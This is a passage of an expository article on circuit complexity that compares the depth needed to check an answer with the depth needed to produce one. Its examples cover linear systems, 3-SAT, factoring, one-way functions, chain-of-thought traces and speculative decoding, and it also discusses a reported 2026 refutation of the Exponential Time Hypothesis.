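A long answer does not by itself take a deeper circuit to compute than to judge. Suppose the answer is a 1,000-bit number, and a shallow circuit can judge claims such as "bit 17 is a 1". Running one copy of that circuit for each bit, in parallel, produces the whole number. This takes 1,000 copies, whereas testing every possible number would take 2^1,000. Computing requires more depth than judging only if the answer is long and its parts are hard to judge separately but easy to judge together.

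Systems of linear equations are a good example:

- x + y + z = 9
- 2x − y + z = 5
- x + 2y − z = 4

Substituting the proposed solution x = 2, y = 3, z = 4 into the three equations gives left sides of 9, 5 and 4, which match the right sides. For n equations in n unknowns, this check takes n² multiplications, n sums and n comparisons. TC0 circuits can multiply numbers and add long lists of them, and the equations can be checked in parallel, so the check is in TC0.

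The usual way to solve the system removes one unknown at a time. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves −3y − z = −13, and subtracting the first from the third leaves y − 2z = −5. Combining these gives −7z = −28, so z = 4, y = 3 and x = 2. With n unknowns, this method takes about n rounds, each using the results of the one before. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s how to solve such systems in a depth that grows only with the square of log n, but nobody knows how to do it in constant depth.

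There is also reason to doubt that anyone will find a TC0 circuit that solves linear systems, because linear equations can count routes. Suppose arrows lead from A to C and D, and from each of those to B. Let r be the number of routes from a point to B. Then r(C) = 1, r(D) = 1 and r(A) = r(C) + r(D) = 2. In general, the number of routes from a point is the sum of the numbers for the points its arrows lead to. Making a separate copy of every point for each step of the journey removes any loops, and the system then has exactly one solution. A route from A to B exists exactly when r(A) is greater than zero. A TC0 circuit that solved linear systems could therefore decide whether routes exist, and TC0 would equal NL. So if TC0 ≠ NL, solving a linear system requires greater circuit depth than checking a solution.

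How much easier checking is than solving depends on how much of the solution the checker sees. The complete list of values is a witness. Unlike a list of routes, it can prove that no route exists, because the system has only one solution and r(A) = 0 in that case. Judging the bare answer "r(A) is greater than zero" is as hard as deciding whether a route exists. A language model that reports the value of only one unknown therefore leaves out most of what makes its solution easy to check.

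### Satisfying assignments and factors

In 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, the input is a list of clauses, each of which contains up to three conditions joined by "or". The task is to set the variables to true or false so that every clause holds. Here is a small instance:

- a or b or not c
- not a or c or d
- not b or c or not d
- not a or not c or not d

Setting a and c to true and b and d to false satisfies all four clauses. a satisfies the first clause, c the second, b the third and d the fourth. A circuit can look up all the values at once and combine the results with one AND gate, so this check is in AC0 and doesn't need majority gates.

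If a TC0 circuit could find satisfying assignments for 3-SAT, it could also decide whether one exists by checking its output, which would put all of NP in TC0. Conversely, if TC0 equaled NP, it would also equal P. A polynomial-time algorithm could then find an assignment by fixing the variables one at a time and testing at each step whether the rest of the formula still has a solution, so a TC0 circuit could find one too. The gap in depth for 3-SAT therefore exists exactly if TC0 ≠ NP, the weakest conjecture in the previous section's table.

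Factoring is different because checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication, which is in TC0. Finding the factors by trying primes in order takes 23 attempts, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of digits. Much faster methods exist, but no published one runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

The gap for factoring depends on the assumption that factoring is outside TC0. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish this, since nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and most theorists believe it is not. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that their product is 8,051, but not that 83 and 97 are prime. For large factors, primality needs a separate check, and the polynomial-time primality test of 2002 is not known to fit in constant depth.

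### Functions that are shallow in one direction

All the gaps so far depend on unproved assumptions when the producer is a TC0 circuit. For AC0 circuits, a very simple function gives a gap without any such assumption.

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Consider a function that replaces every bit of a string except the last with the XOR of itself and its right-hand neighbor, so that 1011 becomes 1101. No two strings give the same result, so the original is always recoverable. A proposed original is easy to check by applying the function to it and comparing the output with the given result, since each output bit depends on at most two input bits. But the first bit of the original is 1 exactly when the result contains an odd number of 1s, so recovering it means computing parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

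For constant-precision transformers, there is a proven gap between checking an answer and producing it in one pass, provided the checker has enough padding. With log precision, the gap disappears in this example because threshold circuits can compute all the necessary parities at once.

Johan Håstad proved in 1987 that the difference can be much larger. He found permutations of n-bit strings (functions that give every string a different output of the same length) in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits, yet inverting the function is P-complete. The XOR example suggests one way to build such a function from a circuit. The function takes a string with one bit for each of the circuit's inputs and one for each of its gates. It leaves the circuit's input bits unchanged and replaces each gate's bit with the XOR of that bit and the value the gate would output, given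 the bits for the two wires that feed it. Each output bit depends on at most three bits of the string.

Inverting this function evaluates the circuit when the result consists of some input followed by zeros. Each zero means that a gate's bit in the original string matched what the gate would output. The only original string that fits therefore lists the correct value of every gate, and its last bit is the circuit's output. If the chosen circuit can evaluate other circuits, the inversion is P-complete.

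An ordinary computer can easily invert the function by working through the gates in order, so the gap is purely one of depth and is unrelated to P versus NP. It exists if TC0 ≠ P. The string the checker receives is also a trace, since it records every intermediate value.

All this assumes that the producer has to deliver the whole answer in one pass. Language models usually spread a long answer over many passes, which can close the gap if the order is right. A model that recovers the XOR string from right to left only has to combine two bits at each step, while a model that starts from the left has to compute the parity of the whole string before it can write anything. Håstad's kind of permutation becomes easy if the model writes the gates' values in order. Writing token by token doesn't make a satisfying assignment easier to produce, because the model has to determine whether the rest of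 the formula can be satisfied before it can safely choose a value for the first variable.

### Cryptographic one-way functions

Håstad's result concerns the worst case, so a shallow circuit might still invert his permutations on most inputs. Cryptography needs one-way functions, which *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) defines as easy to compute and hard to invert. The standard requirement is that every efficient algorithm fails to invert them on nearly all random inputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. A proof would imply P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply that they exist. *Average-Case Complexity* describes functions that are NP-hard to invert in the worst case, but also gives evidence that NP-completeness may never be enough to guarantee hardness on typical inputs.

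Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz showed in *Cryptography in NC0*, first presented in 2004, that if any one-way function is computable in NC1, there is one whose output bits each depend on only four input bits. Multiplication is in TC0, and therefore in NC1, so such a function exists if factoring large random numbers is hard.

Their method replaces a function's output with a longer, randomized version that carries the same information and spreads the work of computing it over many small pieces. Parity is the simplest case. To encode the parity of four bits x₁ to x₄, pick three random bits r₁, r₂ and r₃ and output:

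- x₁ XOR r₁
- r₁ XOR x₂ XOR r₂
- r₂ XOR x₃ XOR r₃
- r₃ XOR x₄

Each random bit appears twice, so XORing all four outputs cancels the random bits and leaves the parity of the original bits. Apart from that parity, the outputs look completely random. Each output depends on at most three bits. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz found encodings like this for every function in NC1.

The encoding also preserves one-wayness. If someone could invert the encoded version of a function f, they could also invert f. Given f(x), they could add random bits to make a valid encoding of it, invert that encoding, and read off an input that f maps to f(x).

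If a transformer with enough padding can compute a one-way function in one pass, it can also check a proposed input that way, but every polynomial-time method for finding such an input fails on nearly all random instances. A transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P, so writing out its reasoning would not help it find an input either.

| What the producer must find | Checking is in | Producing is harder if |
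|---|---|---|
| The string behind a list of neighboring XORs | AC0 | The producer is limited to AC0 (proved) |
| All unknowns of a linear system | TC0 | TC0 ≠ NL |
| The input of a Håstad permutation | AC0 | TC0 ≠ P |
| A satisfying assignment for 3-SAT | AC0 | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Two factors of a number | TC0 | Factoring is outside TC0 |
| The input of a four-bit one-way function | AC0 | NC1 contains a one-way function |

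### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Trying every candidate also works for long answers if width is unlimited. A constant-depth circuit with 2^n copies of the 3-SAT checker can solve any formula with n variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how much of this work a better algorithm could avoid. They conjectured that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(εn) steps. The best earlier algorithms needed about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.39n). If the hypothesis is true, researchers may still be able to lower the 0.39, but not arbitrarily close to zero.

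OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), internal models at both companies found their algorithms on 16 October, and the companies published them within hours of each other on 26 October, along with proofs for the proof checker Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but the weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

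Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time for both algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction of n in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, which the hypothesis ruled out, but it shrinks very slowly. If the constant hidden in the O notation were 1, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10^100 variables.

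Both of OpenAI's algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of them with a small example. Take two clauses, "a or b" and "b or c". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Because the clauses share the variable b, an algorithm can't count the solutions of each clause separately and multiply. If a formula's 100 variables were split into two halves with no clause connecting them, an algorithm could do this and would try only 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100.

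The method rewrites the problem with an adjustable number T. In the second clause only, it replaces b with the blend (1 − T)b + Tc. The total count is then a formula in T, in this case 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c", which no longer contains b, so the problem splits in two. The part with a and b has three solutions and the part with c has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. Because the formula is a straight line, its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 are enough to calculate its value at T = 0, which is 5, the count for the original problem.

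Large formulas do not split into separate parts so neatly. The parts have to share a few summary numbers, such as how many variables in another part are true, and the algorithm has to go through every combination of them. It also needs several values of T and several rates of change at each. The difficult part of OpenAI's proof is keeping the total work well below 2^n steps. OpenAI's sharper bound and Anthropic's algorithm both use a different technique, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

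### How far the refutation narrows the gap

Checking an assignment still takes constant depth and a single reading of the formula. The refutation shows that finding one takes less work than most researchers had assumed, but the new running time is still far from polynomial. Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt formulated in 1990. It implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms are slower than that, because they divide the n in the exponent by something like √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, then P ≠ NP, and the gap in depth for 3-SAT exists.

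Some other NP problems become easier to the same degree. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) names vertex cover, which is finding a small set of points that touches every connection in a network, and independent set, which is finding a large set of points with no connections between them. The improvement doesn't obviously extend to problems whose solution must form one connected piece. The natural way to express connectedness in a logical formula uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs what the new algorithms save.

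None of this makes any real formula easier to solve. Dias and Lima calculated that if the hidden constant in OpenAI's general bound were 3, the algorithm would beat trying every assignment only above about 10^126 variables. They also traced the constants in the proof of OpenAI's sharper method and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no improvement until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves Anthropic's algorithm but still estimates that it overtakes the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

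Encryption appears to be safe from the new algorithms too. Tamindir reports that Williams asked OpenAI early on whether they broke any encryption systems, and that the company had checked and was reasonably confident they did not. Factoring shows why a faster 3-SAT algorithm need not help break encryption. Multiplying two 1,000-bit numbers by the school method takes about a million one-bit multiplications, so a direct translation of the factoring problem into 3-SAT has more than a million variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new bound would allow around 2^700,000 steps, while trying every 1,000-bit factor takes at most 2^1,000.

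## Can one pass check a chain that took many passes to write?

Satisfying assignments and the other long answers in the previous section happen to be easy to check, but a trace makes the result of any computation easy to check, because it splits a long calculation into short steps that can be checked in parallel. One forward pass can therefore check a chain of thought that took thousands of passes to write, if the chain includes every step.

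### Checking every step at once

Suppose a computation moves through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and a fixed rule determines each state from the one before it and the input. A checker receives the input and a list of claimed states. It accepts the list if:

- s₀ is the correct starting state for the input.
- For every i from 1 to T, state sᵢ follows from sᵢ₋₁ by the rule.
- s_T contains the announced answer.

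Any list that passes must end in the right answer. The starting state is right, so s₁ is right, so s₂ is right, and so on to the end. This argument has T steps, but a mathematician works through it once to prove that the method is sound for every list, and the checker doesn't have to repeat it. The checker runs T + 2 tests, none of which uses the result of another.

If a circuit of depth d can run one of these tests, copies of it can run all of them in parallel, and a single AND gate can combine the results. The total depth is d + 1, regardless of the trace's length. The number of gates grows in proportion to T, so if each test is in AC0 and the trace has polynomial length, the whole check is also in AC0.

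*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a chain of thought in nearly the same way, as a series of step tests joined by AND. Here each test may depend on everything written so far, which suits language models because each new token they produce also depends on the whole chain before it. The depth is still that of one test plus one AND gate.

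In the five-cup example, each instruction below has five digits, which list the cups' old positions in their new order. The instruction 23451 moves the first cup to the end, and 54321 reverses the row.

| Line | Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | ABCDE |
| 1 | 23451 | BCDEA |
| 2 | 21345 | CBDEA |
| 3 | 13245 | CDBEA |
| 4 | 54321 | AEBDC |
| 5 | 31245 | BAEDC |
| 6 | 12354 | BAECD |

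To test line 4, the checker reverses CDBEA and compares the result with AEBDC. It can take CDBEA as given, because the test for line 3 checks whether CDBEA is right. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible instructions, so a table of 14,400 correct combinations is enough to test any line of any such trace.

Suppose someone copies line 3 incorrectly, as CDEBA. Line 3 no longer follows from line 2, and line 4 no longer follows from line 3, so two tests fail even though the final answer is right. A rejected trace can therefore still have a correct answer.

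A mistake in the working looks different. If the person solving the problem writes CDEBA on line 3 and then follows the remaining instructions correctly, the next lines are ABEDC, EABDC and EABCD. Four of the six results are wrong, including the answer, but only the test for line 3 fails. A checker that accepted any trace in which most steps passed their tests would accept this one.

The AND gate therefore has to reject a chain if any step fails, which is a problem when the checker makes mistakes. If a trained network wrongly rejects one correct step in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 63% of correct thousand-step chains. If it misses a single bad step, it may accept a wrong answer.

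Finding the product of such a list is NC1-complete, so one pass can't do it for lists of every length unless TC0 = NC1. Random lists are probably hard to multiply too. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers lists drawn at random from the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are the ones that an even number of swaps can produce. It shows that finding their products is hard on average for constant-depth threshold circuits, assuming a conjecture somewhat stronger than TC0 ≠ NC1. Any list of running products is still as easy to check as the one above.

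### Running parities

For constant-precision transformers, the same kind of gap can be proved without any conjecture. Take the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. Their running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the last entry shows that the number of 1s is even. Each entry is the XOR of the previous entry and the next input bit, so checking it involves only three bits. An AC0 circuit can check every entry and combine the results with an AND, although no AC0 circuit can compute parity from the input bits alone.

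The XOR example in the previous section used the same list, written in the opposite direction. In that example the producer had to output the whole string, whereas here the answer is a single bit. Checking the bare answer "even" is exactly as hard as finding it, but the running parities make it easy to confirm.

A constant-precision transformer can run this check directly. Each position in the list looks up the matching input bit and the previous entry, and another attention head searches for a failed test. To find the right positions, the network needs a distinct encoding for each one. Li and colleagues use vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of the text length, with a constant number of bits for each number in the vector.

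Log precision closes this gap, as it did for the XOR example, and leaves only conditional ones such as the cup problem's.

### A shallow checker for every problem in NP

A polynomial-time checker for an NP problem may be too serial to run in a single pass, but providing a trace of the checker's work removes this difficulty. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found the underlying idea in the early 1970s.

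Take any NP problem and a Turing machine that verifies its solutions. Record the machine's run as a table with one row for each moment and one column for each cell of the tape. Each row shows the whole tape, with the machine's state marked at the position of the head. Since the head moves at most one cell at a time, the content of a cell depends only on three cells in the row above: the same cell and its two neighbors. A checker can confirm the table with these tests:

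- The first row contains the input, followed by a proposed solution.
- Every later cell agrees with the three cells above it.
- The last row shows the machine accepting.

Testing a single cell involves a fixed number of symbols, however long the input is, so a small lookup table can do it. One AND gate then combines the results of all the tests. Every problem in NP therefore has an AC0 checker, provided the witness contains both the solution and a record of its verification. Whoever prepares the witness still has to do the serial work.

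Cook used essentially this table to prove that satisfiability is NP-complete. In the proof, each bit of the table is a variable and each test becomes a few clauses. The resulting formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some solution makes the machine accept, and the assignment is the completed table. 3-SAT is NP-complete because its assignments can encode traces, which explains why satisfying assignments are so easy to check.

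Such a table needs about a million cells for a verification that takes 1,000 steps, because each step has a row covering the roughly 1,000 positions the head could reach. A shorter record has only one entry per step, as in the chain-of-thought simulation of a Turing machine described earlier. Each entry gives the state, the head's position, the symbol it read and the symbol it wrote.

This shorter record is harder to check, because the symbol that the machine reads may have been on the tape for a long time. The checker has to find the earlier step that wrote the symbol at that position and confirm that the head did not return there in between. If the head was never there before, the symbol has to match the original tape. This condition is first-order, meaning that it uses only "there is", "for every" and comparisons between positions. *Elementary modal logics and circuit complexity* (2026)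 cites the standard theorem that AC0 circuits can test any fixed first-order condition on a finite structure. So the check stays in AC0 when 1,000 entries replace the million cells.

However, each entry has to include the head's position. A record of only the left and right moves would contain the same information, but finding the position from it means counting the moves, which requires threshold gates. How easy a trace is to check therefore depends on what it states explicitly.

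Some problems have proofs that are even simpler to check. *Small Depth Proof Systems* (2013) discusses circuits that read a proof and output the statement it proves, with each output bit depending on a fixed number of bits of the proof. Such circuits exist for some problems that are complete for NC1, P and NP. None exists for majority, which a single gate in a TC0 circuit can solve, so a problem that is easier to solve can have proofs that are harder to check.

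### Replaying a chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought is the trace, and the model supplies the rule for the next step. A single pass over the finished text produces a prediction at every position using only the tokens up to that point, so the prediction after the first 50 tokens is the same whether the text stops there or continues for another 10,000.

One pass over a chain of T tokens recomputes all T predictions, so a checker can compare each one with the token that comes next in the chain. Li and colleagues used this shortcut to score their small transformers.

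Ordinary software can compare the predictions with the tokens, or the network can do it with about two more layers. In the first added layer, each position retrieves the previous position's prediction and compares it with its own token. In the second, the final position searches for a mismatch. Gai and colleagues include this case in their definition. Each step test checks whether the next token is the one the model would generate, and a final test checks whether the answer is "yes".

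For every problem in P, there is a transformer that can write out a solution in a polynomial-length chain, and a slightly deeper one that can check that chain in a single pass. This doesn't depend on any conjecture, but showing that the checker couldn't solve some of these problems in a single pass without the chain requires assuming that TC0 ≠ P.

Replay cuts the serial part of the work from T passes to one, but saves hardly any arithmetic.

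A successful replay shows that the model would have written this chain, but not that the chain is correct. Suppose a model has learned to reverse rows of cups incorrectly and turns CDBEA into AEDBC instead of AEBDC. When the same model replays its chain, it makes the same mistake and finds no mismatch. The proof that a valid trace ends in the right answer assumes that the checker applies the correct rule, so it does not apply to this model.

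Replay is also less straightforward when the model samples tokens from its predicted probabilities, as language models often do. A token in a genuine chain may have been only the second or third most probable, and a check that simply compares each token with the most probable one would reject it.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses parallel replay to make language models write faster. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. An early version, described in *Speculative Decoding* (2022), keeps the draft tokens before the first one that differs from the target model's own choice. It discards the later tokens because the draft model based them on a token that the target model would not have written.

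Later versions also handle random sampling. Suppose the draft model gives a token probability q and the target model gives it probability p. The method accepts the token if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the distribution found by subtracting the draft model's probabilities from the target model's and rescaling what is left (*Cannot Wait to Verify*, 2026).

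For example, suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The draft model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and the target model gives it 50%. The draft model proposes "yes" 80% of the time, and the method accepts that proposal with probability 50/80, so "yes" appears in 50% of cases. The draft model proposes "no" 20% of the time, and the method always accepts it. In the remaining 30% of cases, the method rejects "yes" and substitutes "no", which brings "no" to 50%. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes that the output follows the target model's distribution exactly, however different the draft model is. A poor draft model therefore only makes the process slower.

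The time this saves depends on how often the method accepts the proposed tokens. If each of five proposals has an 80% chance of passing once the earlier ones have passed, one pass of the target model yields about 3.7 tokens on average. This includes one token from the target model itself, which replaces the first rejected proposal or follows the fifth if all five pass. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (2024) improves the yield by judging the proposed tokens jointly instead of one at a time. It proves its rule gives the best possible speedup among checking rules that preserve the output distribution.

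The total arithmetic goes up because the draft model's work is added to the target model's and the method discards some of the tokens. The method saves time on hardware that can process several tokens at once in little more time than one. *Cannot Wait to Verify* points out that the method assumes enough computing power for this parallel check, and that this power sits idle while the draft model generates tokens. The draft model still produces its tokens one by one, but each pass is short.

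Speculative decoding shows that parallel replay works at scale, but it provides no evidence that the resulting text is true. If the target model is confidently wrong, the method reproduces its error.

### When steps are missing

A shorter chain leaves more work for the checker. If the cup trace gives only lines 3 and 6, the checker has to apply three instructions to ABCDE and compare the result with CDBEA, then apply the other three to CDBEA and compare with BAECD. It can still check both gaps at once, but each takes three steps instead of one. In general, if the trace contains only every k-th state, it is k times shorter, and the checker has to do k steps for each gap within its own depth.

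The depth this takes depends on the kind of step. If the steps are permutations, repeatedly multiplying them in pairs covers a gap of k instructions in about log₂ k rounds. For an arbitrary computation, no known general method does much better than carrying out the k steps one after another.

In theory, the checker needs no extra depth for very short gaps, because it can test every possible way to fill in the missing states in parallel. A circuit can use the same method to do the work of a chain of thought of logarithmic length. But the checker must be wide enough to test all the fillings at once. A gap with two missing orders of the cups has 14,400 possible fillings, and a gap with ten has about 6 × 10²⁰. Ten is the logarithm of the length of a list of 1,024 instructions, so the number of fillings counts as polynomial in that length, even though no machine could test that many.

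Larger gaps need more depth unless TC0 = NC1. If a constant-depth threshold circuit could check cup traces that show only every √n-th order, then constant-depth circuits could also multiply permutations, which is NC1-complete. To find the product of m instructions, we can add instructions that leave the cups alone until the list has m² entries. The trace then has to show the same order at every point, which is the product of the original m instructions. We can run 120 copies of the checker, one for each possible order, and only the copy with the correct product will accept. The same argument works if the gaps grow as any fixed power of n.

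Routes allow a similar trade-off between written steps and depth. If a chain names only every k-th stop, the checker has to decide whether a route of k arrows or fewer connects each stop to the next. It can do this by doubling:

1. Mark every pair of points that are the same or have an arrow from the first to the second.
2. Mark every pair (a, b) for which some point m exists such that (a, m) and (m, b) are both marked. The marked pairs now include every route of up to two arrows.
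3. Repeat the second step to cover routes of up to four arrows, then eight, and so on.

Each repetition takes one layer of AND gates and one of OR gates. Ten repetitions are enough for a gap of 1,000 arrows, but with 1,000 points, each repetition has to test a billion combinations of a, m and b.

Doubling explains why a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log n times, with enough padding, can decide whether a route exists without being given any intermediate stops. A checker that can repeat its layers about log k times can accept a route whose listed stops are k arrows apart. A checker with a fixed number of layers needs the gaps between stops to be of limited size.

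An experiment by Gai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many steps a small network can do without writing them out. They trained a three-layer transformer on arithmetic expressions modulo 11 that took 20 steps to simplify, and varied how many of those steps the training chains included. For comparison, they had the same model propose 16 candidates for each step and an oracle pick a valid one. After training on short chains, the model did far worse without the oracle than with it. The unguided model matched the guided one only when the chains included 19 or all 20 steps, and its performance rose sharply between 18 and 19. The experiment tested how well the model produced answers, not how well it checked them. Models trained on shorter chains also get less practice at the later steps, so limited depth may not fully explain the result.

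Mathematical proofs differ in the same way. A terse proof may replace pages of reasoning with "it follows that", leaving the reader to reconstruct them. A proof in Lean has to reduce every inference to fixed rules that a program can apply, although the program may still have to do calculations that a step leaves implicit. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, but only some had Lean proofs. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found one of the written proofs impossible to read without AI help. According to thezvi (2026), the three manuscripts that OpenAI soon withdrew all lacked Lean proofs.

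### Deduction as a search for a path

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of local checking to logical deduction in general. In its training method, several language models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as a reference for training the others. The theoretical analysis assumes that this combined judgment starts out better than any single model's answers. An appendix supports this assumption by arguing that checking a chain of deductions is in TC0, while constructing one is not.

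The appendix represents a deduction problem as a directed graph. Points are possible conclusions, arrows are valid inferences, and a solution is a path from a starting premise s to a goal t. Once a proposed path is listed, a circuit can check it by looking up all its arrows at once.

This half of the argument is correct, and Gai and colleagues show that looking up an arrow does not even need majority gates. For a graph of N points, the circuit checks all N² entries of the table of arrows at once for one that is marked and has the right row and column. The whole check is therefore in AC0. It requires the graph to list its arrows explicitly and the path to leave out no points.

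The other half contains an error. Feng and colleagues claim that finding a path is beyond TC1 unless NL = TC1, where TC1 has the same gates as TC0 but allows depth proportional to log n. This is false because the doubling method decides whether a path exists in about log₂ N rounds, each two gates deep, which places NL inside TC1. Recording a midpoint m for each newly marked pair also allows the path to be recovered. This does not imply that the two classes are equal, since TC1 may contain problems outside NL.

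A weaker version of the claim still holds, and it is enough for ordinary transformers. If TC0 ≠ NL, a transformer can't decide in one pass whether a path exists. It can't construct a path in one pass either, because checking the constructed path would show whether one exists.

Gai and colleagues prove a sound version of this separation. They consider a model that can only answer whether there is an arrow from one point to another. An ordinary program calls the model repeatedly and tracks which points it has reached. For a graph with N points, the program can decide whether a path exists with at most N² calls, or a million for 1,000 points. Under the same assumption, a transformer alone cannot do this for every graph, even with a chain of logarithmic length.

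### Deductions with several premises

Many inferences need more than one premise, which a simple path cannot represent. Feng and colleagues therefore also consider and-or graphs, in which an "or" point holds if at least one point with an arrow to it holds, and an "and" point holds only if all of them do.

They are right that deciding whether a conclusion follows in such a graph is P-hard, but their proof has a mistake. They translate Horn formulas into and-or graphs and claim that a path to the goal corresponds to an assignment that satisfies the formula. Horn formulas consist of facts, rules such as "if a and b, then c", and prohibitions such as "not c", and a path to the goal exists when no assignment satisfies the formula. For example, with the fact a, the rule "if a, then b" and the prohibition "not b", there is a path from a to b and then to a contradiction, because the formula can't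 be satisfied.

The mistake is easy to repair, because reversing the answer to one question gives the answer to the other. A more direct proof turns a circuit of AND and OR gates into an and-or graph, with one point for each gate. Evaluating such circuits is P-complete, so one pass cannot decide what follows in an and-or graph unless TC0 = P.

The larger problem is that the checking method doesn't work for and-or graphs. Suppose c requires both a and b, and only a is true. The graph has an arrow from a to c, so that step passes the test for single arrows, but c does not follow. Feng and colleagues thus prove that finding a deduction is hard for and-or graphs, but they show how to check one only when every inference in the graph has a single premise.

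A better witness restores the match. The producer lists everything it has derived, in order, and the checker applies a test to each entry:

- A starting fact must be among the facts given.
- An "or" point must have at least one of its premises earlier in the list.
- An "and" point must have all of its premises earlier in the list.

The order prevents circular arguments, in which a supports b and b supports a. Each point needs to appear only once, so the list is no longer than the graph. All the tests are first-order conditions, so the check is in AC0, while deciding whether a point follows is P-complete. The gap therefore exists if TC0 ≠ P, a weaker assumption than ordinary paths require.

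Feng and colleagues make a similar claim for graphs that the model has memorized in training, but it holds only if each question specifies which starting facts are true. If the graph is fixed and a question names only a start and a goal, the weights could store the answers to all N² possible questions, so finding a path can be as easy as checking one. When the starting facts vary, a memorized and-or graph acts as a circuit with varying inputs, and 100 possible facts give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many to store. The claim also needs a stronger conjecture, that NL is outside TC0 even when no simple procedure has to generate the circuits, because the weights may encode a different graph for each size.

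Even after these repairs, the theorem has little bearing on the method that Feng and colleagues use to judge answers in their experiments. A model reads a completed response in one pass, and they add up the log probabilities it assigns to the tokens. The sum works as a soft AND, since one very unlikely token can lower the whole score. But it measures how likely the model would have been to write the response, and it doesn't check any inference against a list of valid ones. It also penalizes length. A careful 200-token solution with a probability of 90% per token scores about −21, which is lower than the roughly −14 for a 20-token answer with a probability of 50% per token. Spelling out every step therefore tends to lower a response's score, even though it makes the response easier to check.

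## When is checking harder than producing?

A teacher who wants a factoring exercise picks 83 and 97 and multiplies them to get 8,051, instead of starting with 8,051 and looking for its factors. In the comparisons so far, the producer had to answer a given question. A producer who can choose the question, or choose among many right answers, can work backward like the teacher, and checking can then take more depth than producing.

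### Instructions with a known product

Suppose the producer wants to publish a list of instructions for rearranging five cups, along with the list's correct net effect. It draws random orders r₀, r₁, …, rₙ. For each neighboring pair, it writes the instruction that turns one order into the next. It also writes the single instruction that turns r₀ directly into rₙ, and it keeps the orders to itself. Here is an example with n = 3, in the same notation as the cup trace in the previous section:

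| Random order (kept secret) | Instruction (published) |
|---|---|
| r₀ = CAEBD | |
| r₁ = BDACE | 45213 |
| r₂ = EDCAB | 52431 |
| r₃ = ADBEC | 42513 |
| From r₀ directly to r₃ | 25431 |

The net instruction gives the correct final order for any starting order of the cups. For example, the three instructions turn ABCDE into DEBAC, then CEABD, then BEDCA, and the net instruction, 25431, turns ABCDE into BEDCA in one move.

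In symbols, each instruction is xᵢ = rᵢ₋₁⁻¹rᵢ, where r⁻¹ undoes r and we apply the moves from left to right. In the product x₁x₂…xₙ, every order except the first and last cancels with its own inverse, leaving r₀⁻¹rₙ.

Each published instruction depends on only two of the random orders, so a circuit can look it up in a table of 14,400 rows. The circuit can look up all the instructions at once, so its depth doesn't grow with n. A transformer that has the random orders in its input can do the same in one pass.

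The checker sees only the reordering instructions 45213, 52431 and 42513, and the claim that applying them in order has the same effect as 25431. Deciding whether such a claim is true is NC1-complete, so a single transformer pass can't do it for lists of every length unless TC0 = NC1. The producer can write a false claim as easily as a true one, by replacing the last instruction with a different one.

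The producer's method doesn't make the list easier to multiply. Every possible list is equally likely, and each could have come from 120 different sets of orders, one for each choice of r₀. Random lists are also about as hard to multiply as the worst ones, which *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC1* (2013) credits to Joe Kilian's work of 1988. To multiply any list, we can draw new random orders and replace each xᵢ with rᵢ₋₁⁻¹xᵢrᵢ. This produces a random list, and its product gives the original product once we undo r₀ and rₙ. The producer's list is the result of applying this replacement to instructions that all leave the cups alone. If a shallow circuit could multiply 90% of random lists, another shallow circuit could randomize any list many times, multiply each version, undo r₀ and rₙ, and take the most common answer.

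### The parity version

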